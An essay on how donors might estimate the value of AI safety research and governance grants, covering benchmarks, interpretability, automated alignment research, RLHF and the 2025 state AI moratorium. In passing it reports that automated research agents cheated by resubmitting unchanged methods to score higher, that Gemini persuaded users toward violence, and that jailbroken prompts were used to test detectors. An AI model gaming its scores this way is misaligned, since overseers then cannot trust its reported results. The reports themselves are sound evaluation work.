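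The value of a research agenda depends partly on whether somebody else would have done the work in time. The number of mechanistic interpretability researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in about five years, so for most ideas there are now other people who might try them. The steering method used on Sonnet 4.5 needed only a single pair of prompts, which made it easy to adopt but also made it more likely that another team would have found it. An estimator who gives a simple method a high chance of adoption should therefore often give it a lower chance of being irreplaceable.

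### Why observation does not settle the numbers

GiveWell can compare the death rates of children with and without nets. In the invented example, the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.95%. To detect this difference, a trial that met the usual statistical standards would need more than five million worlds with the programme and as many without it. There is only one world, and if the catastrophe never happens, that alone won't show whether the programme was needed to prevent it or made no difference.

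In *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions*, Kaleem (2024) asked the EA Forum for estimates. A commenter replied that longtermist work, almost by definition, lacks feedback quick enough to correct anyone's model. The commenter quoted the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in this area, acknowledging that it has no robust way of knowing whether success on its shorter-term measures improves the long-term future.

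Some steps in a technical research agenda produce evidence early. Researchers can check whether a detector works on today's models, and anyone can ask whether a company uses it. But the estimate of the research's value depends on what happens with the systems that could cause a catastrophe, which may differ from today's in ways that affect whether the detector works. Even for current models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that test results depend heavily on the chosen examples and prompts. Evaluators therefore struggle to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous.

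Papers and citations are easier to count, but their number grows with the number of researchers, whether or not the work lowers any risk. Technical scores can also mislead. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The team hoped each feature would correspond to a concept a person could name. They measured how accurately a few features could reproduce the original activity, and found designs that improved this score. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, because he could not tell whether a better score made the technique more useful.

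Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, some of which contained unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying). A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on prompts like those in its training set but clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

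*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports another weakness in the usual scores. It applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability and accuracy as features from trained models. A donor who judged the field by these scores could have paid for years of improvement without knowing whether anyone understood models better. Smith and colleagues still found sparse autoencoders useful for finding misleading patterns in their own data, though they thought simpler methods could probably have done the same.

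### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often report safety progress as a rise in benchmark scores. But if a score rises whenever models become more capable, it would have risen without any safety research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a measure of general capability. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and the researchers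 counted anything below 40% as low.

Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, on which an AI model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, on which users vote for the better of two answers. Researchers had used both to measure how well models follow human preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "alignment" score as safety progress, which the paper calls safetywashing. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test can be unrelated to both capability and safety.

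Capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that an evaluator might consider GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. BBQ, a popular bias test, includes many questions whose correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model can get these wrong because it holds a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ was more closely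 correlated with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

The format of a benchmark mattered too, since benchmarks graded by an AI model tended to resemble one another even if they were about different concepts. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may consist of several things that need not occur together. But a donor can't treat a higher score on one benchmark as a general gain in safety.

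A smaller study by independent researchers found the same problem in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of what agents did, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result. A model that tries to carry out harmful tasks and fails can still appear safe on AgentHarm.

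R-Judge's main score has a different flaw. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced valid answers. The researchers ran each model only once, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but the 0.69 depends only on the share of unsafe records in the test.

### How quickly an agenda's value can change

In Trazzi's thread, Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, gave another reason for the lack of estimates. Interpretability and similar agendas can come in and out of fashion within a few years, so each estimate stays useful for less time. She said one study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

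Research priorities can change quickly. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith and colleagues) announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and said it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The following month, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Both groups had first-hand knowledge of the field, but they publicly moved in opposite directions within about a month.

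Around the start of December 2025, the DeepMind team said it had also given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It had found the progress disappointing, and newer models showed behaviour, such as recognising tests, that researchers could now study directly. Nanda and colleagues decided to start each project from a problem that matters for the safety of AGI, choose a measurable task on current models that tracks that problem, and try the simplest method first. They kept using interpretability skills and tools but judged them by results on such tasks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers already work on this agenda.

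Some researchers think this was a mistake. A commenter on the announcement argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so before they had their theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that researchers who expect small steps to reduce the risk should prefer them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to judging the work by chosen tasks, calling the older programme a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify beforehand.

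If that description is right, an estimator cannot say which failure the older programme would address, and a five-step calculation will tend to undervalue it. The DeepMind team does not rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could work with more time. Its results are good evidence that sparse autoencoders were a poor tool for some tasks in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what ten more years of basic research would achieve.

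### When AI systems can do the research

The chance that nobody else would do the work in time now depends partly on AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve in seven days of work. The Claude copies recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried their best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

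A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receive a score on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general capability.

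The agents improved the scores for all ten problems. Their best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

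The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted one idea each time and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, which probably made it look better than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one, so the gap between the best methods was much smaller than the gap between the averages.

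In another part of the study, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores came from automated audits of the same ten problems, so they do not show that the two versions are almost equally safe overall. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

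Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The agents also could not work on a problem without a benchmark, because they would have had no score to improve. The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

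For this kind of work, a grant to a human team may only produce a result sooner. Suppose agents would find the same fix two years later, and there is a 10% chance that the fix is needed before then. In the invented example, the chance that nobody else would have produced the result in time would fall from 30% to 10%, and the value of the programme would fall from 5 basis points to about 1.7. Work that agents cannot yet do may also become more valuable. Anthropic suggested after its first experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. A donor who agrees might pay people to discover new failures and build tests for them, at least until agents can do that too.

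### Whether the research helps or harms

Anyone estimating an agenda's value also has to ask whether its success would lower the risk at all. The best-documented dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argued in a 2023 assessment that researchers had to solve the basic problem before they could make progress on harder ones. Several more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use the same components, and he thought building RLHF would show where it fails.

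Critics say that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano accepted that it had some such effect. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these wild guesses, and did not think that delaying the public's discovery of AI by about a week would have been worth much.

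One commenter thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment on the order of $10 billion, mostly because of RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic because many of the same people worked there.

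Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. He also objected to how the critic assigned credit. Many other events affected AI investment, including decisions at Google and Microsoft, and giving each of them as much credit as the critic gave RLHF would explain far more than 100% of the change. Christiano also thought that the leader of the team behind ChatGPT would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, if others had not.

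This last argument reduces the estimated benefit as well as the estimated harm. If another team would have built RLHF a few months later, Christiano's work also brought forward the safety research that depended on it by only a few months. The critic similarly complained that people who defended RLHF in earlier discussions had said it probably wouldn't happen without them. The chance that others would have done the work therefore matters more for the size of the effect than for whether it is good or bad.

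In the race model from the previous section, if RLHF brought AGI forward by three days, it had to bring a solution to alignment forward by more than three days to lower the risk. Christiano estimated only how much sooner AGI would arrive, and the critic's $10 billion would have to be converted into days before anyone could compare it. Neither had a way to measure how much sooner alignment would be solved, so their dispute leaves it uncertain whether RLHF raised or lowered the risk.

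Research can also do harm by giving developers false confidence. Suppose an interpretability tool catches half the models with hidden aims. If a developer relies on it and drops an older check that would have caught 60%, more dangerous models get through, even though the tool works as well as its makers claimed. Critics raised a similar worry about RLHF, which can remove visible bad behaviour and leave problems that human raters do not notice. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of such problems for study. This answer is convincing for researchers who look for the problems, but a company that wants to release a product has less reason to look for them.

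### Why agendas cannot be valued one at a time

A correct estimate for one agenda can become wrong when a donor funds another. The table shows two invented examples, each with a pair of agendas, A and B. In both examples, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither agenda receives funding.

| Funded | Risk if A and B are two detectors for the same problem | Risk if A builds tests and B uses them to find fixes |
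|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only A | 6% | 10% |
| Only B | 6% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 4% |

The two detectors are substitutes. Each would lower the risk by four percentage points on its own, but funding both would lower it by only five, because they mostly catch the same models. The second detector therefore adds one point, and an estimator who valued the two separately would wrongly expect a total of eight. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders were also substitutes for detecting harmful requests. Once a probe that needed little compute was almost perfect, a better autoencoder could add very little.

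The tests and the fixes are complements. Each is worth nothing alone, but together they lower the risk by six points. Anthropic's automated researchers depended on benchmarks in this way. Its audit of Sonnet 4.5 also needed both alignment tests and steering, because the tests gave a false 0% on their own and steering would have revealed nothing without them.

An estimator can divide the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each agenda adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Each detector then gets 2.5 points, and the tests and fixes get three points each. These shares add up to the total value, but a donor who relies on them can misjudge the next grant. If someone has already funded one detector, the other adds one point, and if someone has already funded the tests, finding the fixes adds all six.

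A donor needs to know what other funders will support, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of agendas. If each of ten agendas can be funded or not, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a complete model would need a risk estimate for each.

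## What AI governance work changes

A detector for hidden aims lowers the risk only if developers use it, and a law can require them to. Estimators can value a campaign for such a law as they value a research agenda, by multiplying estimates for each step, but most of the campaign's steps depend on politicians, companies and courts.

### A campaign for a bill

Take a bill that would make the developers of the most advanced AI models let independent experts test them before release. The value per dollar of a campaign for this bill is:

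value per dollar = (p₁ − p₀) × s × r ÷ c

Here p₁ is the chance that the bill passes with the campaign, p₀ is the chance that it passes without the campaign, and s is the chance that the government enforces the law and the law lasts long enough to matter. If both happen, existential risk falls by r. The campaign costs c.

Suppose a $2 million campaign raises the chance of passage from 20% to 25%, s is 40%, and r is 10 basis points. The campaign lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.2 basis points, at a price of $10 million per basis point. That is a tenth of what Zhang was comfortable paying. The table varies one factor at a time. All the numbers are invented.

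| Factor | Central value | Range | Price per basis point | What an estimator can go by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2M | $1.5–3M | $7.5–15M | The campaign's budget |
| Rise in the chance of passage | 5 points | 1–10 points | $5–50M | Forecasts and vote counts, plus a guess about what would happen without the campaign |
| Chance of enforcement and survival | 40% | 20–60% | $7–20M | The record of similar laws |
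| Reduction in risk | 10 basis points | 0.5–50 | $2–200M | A guess |

A forecaster can estimate p₁ quite well. The bill either passes by a certain date or doesn't, so anyone can check the forecaster's record on similar questions. According to 80,000 Hours, rough calculations can help grantmakers with questions such as a bill's chance of getting through Congress. Lawyers can estimate s from how similar laws have fared in court and in practice, though it may take years to find out whether their estimates were right.

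Nobody observes p₀ for a bill that had a campaign. To reliably detect a rise in the chance of passing from 20% to 25%, a researcher would need about 1,100 bills with campaigns and as many without. That is far fewer than the five million worlds needed to test a research agenda, and the law firm Goodwin counted more than 1,000 AI bills going through state legislatures in mid-2025. But these bills differ a great deal, and campaigners tend to pick bills that already have a chance, so campaigns would appear to work even if they changed nothing.

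The last row of the table has the widest range, and people do not always agree on what they are estimating. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one person thought that a grantmaker with $8 million might improve US AI policy by 5%, since influential think tanks were asking for $2–5 million each. Another replied that about 30 good explanatory videos would probably achieve that, because the government's competence on existential risk from AI was so close to zero that 5% of it was very little. The second commenter also thought that "5%" was so poorly defined that any clarification could change the estimate wildly.

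### The defeat of the state AI moratorium

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans then changed it so that states would have to stop regulating AI to receive federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

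At the end of June, Republican Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the moratorium with a compromise. According to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, their version would have lasted five years and exempted some laws, such as those protecting children or country musicians. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

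Many people had campaigned for this result, and their accounts of it differ:

- Cantwell's office, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists her letters, speeches and meetings over the preceding weeks. It also mentions opposition from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks on the left and right.
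- Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that pressure from a wide range of groups was key. The opponents included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.
- AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives most of the credit to conservatives. One of them, the activist Mike Davis, went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators, and AP reports that he also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.
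- 80,000 Hours points to the campaign's philanthropic support but does not say which grants mattered, and Coefficient is its own main funder.

These accounts can all be true, but the groups cannot each take full credit. If five campaigns each have an independent 30% chance of stopping a bill, together they have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Removing one would lower the chance to 76%, so each adds only about seven percentage points. A donor who paid for one campaign and gave it full credit for stopping the bill would overstate its effect more than tenfold.

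The 99–1 vote is also a poor guide to how close the result was. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a blog post from that week, quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium just after Blackburn withdrew from the deal. With all 47 Democrats, that would have given 50 votes to remove it, one short of a majority, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice-president votes for it. Davis replied that there were already more than three, and support for the moratorium soon fell so far that Cruz voted to remove his own measure. The only senator who voted to keep it opposed every amendment on principle.

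A grant therefore mattered if it helped to move one of the first few Republicans, because senators who joined once the moratorium was bound to fail only changed the margin. To show that a particular grant made the difference, a funder would need evidence that the grantee reached an undecided senator, that this contact influenced the senator's decision, and that nobody else would have made the same case to the same office in time. Dated vote counts and interviews with Senate staff could provide some of this evidence, especially if the staff had no reason to please the grantee.

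In her public explanation, Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a framework for online privacy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but on this evidence a donor to a child-safety group is more likely to have influenced her than a donor to research on existential risk.

Even unusually good evidence of a grant's influence can leave it uncertain what would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in late 2020, describes a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft the law that became the Nunn–Lugar Act. By 2013 the resulting programme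 had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on senators. That is far more evidence of influence than anyone has published about a grant to fight the moratorium. But according to a book Carter co-wrote, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them. The foundations may have improved the law or brought it forward without being the reason it passed.

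### How long a victory lasts

Donors who fought the moratorium did not permanently protect state laws. Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. They dropped it after members of their own party objected, but *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the effort was not over. Encode, an AI policy group, later joined five other organisations in petitioning a Democratic member of Congress not to support another such bill.

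If opponents have a 30% chance of success each year, the states have a 34% chance of keeping their powers for three years (0.7³). Treating the first victory as permanent would overstate its value, and an estimate that assumes later victories has to include the cost of the campaigns to win them.

Opponents can also respond to the campaign itself. Supporters of a federal ban argue that companies waste time and money complying with many different state laws, so each new state law gives them another example. Suppose the bill in the invented case above is a state bill, and other states' laws together lower existential risk by 50 basis points. If the campaign adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance that Congress overrides those laws, the expected loss is 0.2 basis points. That loss cancels the whole benefit, even though nobody could measure such a small change in the chance.

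Elections can change an organisation's prospects just as much. Claire Zabel pointed out in Trazzi's thread that a group working mainly with one political party might become far less effective when that party loses. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting groups on both sides. The coalition against the moratorium shows that this approach can work in AI policy, although its members may not agree on the next bill.

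### Whether the law would help

Even if a campaign succeeds and the law lasts, the law could increase the risk of a catastrophe. In 2020, Muehlhauser did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce that risk, or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI in general would help, because the resulting economic growth might make politics more cooperative, but faster progress would leave less time to prepare.

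He called this "sign uncertainty" and said he met it more often in governance than in technical alignment. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 40 units if it otherwise does nothing, but only 20 if it also has a 20% chance of doing equally large harm. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few great successes can therefore much more easily tolerate a grant that will probably do nothing than one that might backfire.

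A law's effect may also depend on events long after it passes. A government that can block the release of an AI model could use that power to prevent a catastrophe, or a later government could use it to keep the best models for itself. The moratorium's defeat is hard to value for the same reason. Many of the laws that Cantwell wanted to protect dealt with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, which have little to do with human extinction. For a longtermist donor, the value of that victory depends mostly on whether states later pass good laws on more dangerous systems.

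In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed specialists to find out which policies they thought would help. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, went to 229 people whom the organisers believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. An intermediate goal is more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular project. In global health, an example would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine.

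The researchers asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 such goals. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", a high-level plan by which humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Other questions covered the risk of existential catastrophe and the date by which such AI might arrive. The answers make it possible to check whether people who favour different policies also expect different futures.

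MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey but put the results in a separate folder with rules about sharing them. Readers had to request access until July 2023, when MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules. The announcement does not include the spread of answers or name the goals that some respondents thought harmful, so the survey has helped less than it could to settle the public argument over which policies might backfire. The survey's main question also does not show whether someone was unenthusiastic about funding a goal because they thought it would do harm or because they thought it would make little difference.

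In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts in 2023 about 50 safety practices for companies developing AGI, such as outside audits and risk assessments before release. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. But they were judging what companies should do, not what donors should fund. An expert could want every company to accept audits and still expect a campaign to make audits compulsory to fail or provoke a backlash.

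Rethink Priorities did its survey just before the release of ChatGPT. One of its researchers later said that the release and other events had greatly changed governance work by opening opportunities for policy. Funders also became more willing to name policies they favoured. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because its views were changing too quickly. In April 2023, Muehlhauser's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* listed policies that he thought would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

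In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that the right policy goals depend greatly on how one thinks the world can get through the arrival of powerful AI. They consider three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. Putting all advanced AI development under one government might reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk that a small group seizes power. A donor who is unsure which danger is greatest would not know whether to fund a campaign for this or oppose it.

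### How Founders Pledge justified its grants

Founders Pledge made about $1.16 million in governance grants to five groups in the first half of 2026. The charity wanted to help regulators test AI models and to protect the institutions that do the testing, which may not last. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) includes some figures about the grantees but does not estimate how much any grant would lower the risk.

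| Recipient | Grant | What the money pays for | Figures besides the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office | A fall of over 50 percentage points in harmful compliance by Google's Gemini after an earlier test |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Groups that coordinate AI and biosecurity policy organisations | About 130 organisations |
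| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | Length of the project, six months |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work to defend British AI safety policy | None on the likely effect |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results | 400 members |

The FAR.AI figure is the only one that measures a change in an AI model's behaviour. FAR.AI found that Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when made directly. Google then built its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics. This is good evidence that FAR.AI can find problems that a company will fix. It is weaker evidence for the new grant, which pays for tests that a regulator would use. A fall in compliance with requests for propaganda is also very different from a fall in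 existential risk.

The timing of the EU grants is easier to defend. The EU AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge thought it needed usable tests by then. Even if another donor would have paid for the tests six months later, the grants could still have mattered. Founders Pledge also argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond whatever their politics, and cites an executive order that Trump signed in June on testing models before release. If this is right, p₀ is high for almost any law on testing, so a campaign for one adds little. Improving the tests would then be a better use of the money, because a law that requires poor tests may make people feel safe without making them safer.

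Founders Pledge's case for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience depends on its belief that defending Britain's AI Security Institute now costs far less than rebuilding it later. Britain spent years building the institute, and political support for it has weakened. Founders Pledge gives no figure for either cost, or for how much polling and press coverage would improve the institute's chance of survival.

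At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, a $100,000 grant is worth making if it lowers existential risk by a thousandth of a basis point. If keeping the institute lowers the risk by one basis point, the grant has to raise its chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points. That sounds easy for almost any small grant to a competent group, so the calculation gives a donor little help in choosing between such grants. A small mistake could also make the grant harmful. If the media campaign made AI safety look like one party's cause and lowered the institute's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, the harm would equal the benefit Founders Pledge needed to justify the grant.

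Founders Pledge at least published its reasons, so other donors can dispute its claim that defending the institute is cheap, or ask the EU AI Office whether the office used the tests. One critic complains that the major AI safety funders have no written criteria for most governance grants.

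## How assumptions about the future and about values change the ranking

When a donor compares two projects that both lower the chance of extinction, the value of the future that extinction would destroy, V, cancels out. Suppose that, for the same money, an interpretability programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points and a campaign for a testing law lowers it by 0.01. The programme is three times as good whether V covers only the people alive today or also trillions of their descendants.

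This works only if V is positive. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness would consider V negative and prefer whichever project did less to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about making future generations more likely to exist.

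### Survival, quality and people alive today

How good the future would be also affects the ranking when one project makes humanity more likely to survive and another improves the future if it does. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the future would then be, on average, 20% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2% of the value of the best possible future. Raising the average quality of the future from 20% to 21% adds 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, which is 4.5 times as much. But if the average future would already be 95% as good as possible, the survival project would add 0.95%, slightly more than the 0.9% from a one-point improvement in quality.

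*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against "Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for a committed longtermist. This depends partly on how good the best futures could be, and on whether people would come to agree on moral questions without help. If they would, the future may turn out well anyway, and there is less to gain from trying to improve it.

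Comparisons with global health also depend on V. If only people now alive count, the Congolese nets, at $4,100 per death averted, are a better buy than longtermist work at Ajeya Cotra's price of $20 billion per basis point. Longtermist work becomes the better buy once the donor counts enough future generations. Claire Zabel listed several such problems in Trazzi's thread, including how to value people who do not yet exist and how many beings the far future will contain.

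### When beliefs about AI reverse the order

The ranking of two agendas can depend on how hard alignment is, even when both aim only to prevent extinction. Here, alignment is hard if today's training methods would fail on much more capable systems, and easy if they would mostly work. Under agenda A, researchers look for entirely new methods, while under agenda B they help companies apply the existing ones. The values in the table are invented.

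| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Expected value at a 20% chance of "hard" | Expected value at a 50% chance of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Agenda B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

If h is the chance that alignment is hard, A is better when

2h + 0.1(1 − h) > 0.4h + 0.8(1 − h),

which means when h is above about 30%. Two donors can agree on all four values and still fund different agendas, because one thinks h is 20% and the other thinks it is 50%.

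A donor can also use the threshold to tell which disagreements to ignore. A is the better choice whether h is 50% or 90%. Near the threshold, it can be worth paying to find out who is right. At h = 30%, the better choice is B, with an expected value of 0.68. A donor who could learn the truth first would choose A in the hard case and B in the easy one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.16. If value grows in proportion to spending, this donor could spend up to about 40% of the budget on settling the question and still do more good than by funding B immediately. Donors can't buy such an answer, but the calculation is a reason to fund experiments that would change h substantially.

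Timelines, meaning beliefs about when very powerful AI will arrive, have a similar effect. Consider a programme that trains doctoral students in alignment and another that builds tests for the models regulators deal with now. If powerful AI arrives in three years, most of the students will finish too late to help, and the tests may be among the few safeguards in use. If it arrives in twenty years, the students can each contribute more than a decade of research, but the tests will be obsolete long before then. A donor who expects powerful AI soon should therefore favour the tests, and one who expects it later should favour the training. Short timelines also raise the value of any work that can finish in time, because fewer other people will have had time to do it.

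Even donors who give only to global health may have to think about timelines. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* asks what would happen to GiveWell's estimates if the world were going to end in, say, 5 to 15 years, and guesses that the order of the best charities might change a lot. A rough calculation supports this. If a net campaign saves a child's life for $4,100 and the child lives another 60 years, each year of life costs about $68. If everyone dies in ten years, each year costs $410. A programme that relieves pain this year at $150 per healthy year would be less cost-effective than the nets in the first case but more cost-effective in the second.

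### Estimates for each worldview

On 6 September 2025, Neel Nanda suggested in Trazzi's thread that an evaluator might state a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions about how AI will develop and what matters, and publish estimates of what an extra million dollars would achieve if those assumptions were true. Nanda thought any analysis that did not acknowledge the field's enormous basic disagreements was "pretty doomed", but he saw some promise in grouping similar worldviews and working out what makes sense according to each group.

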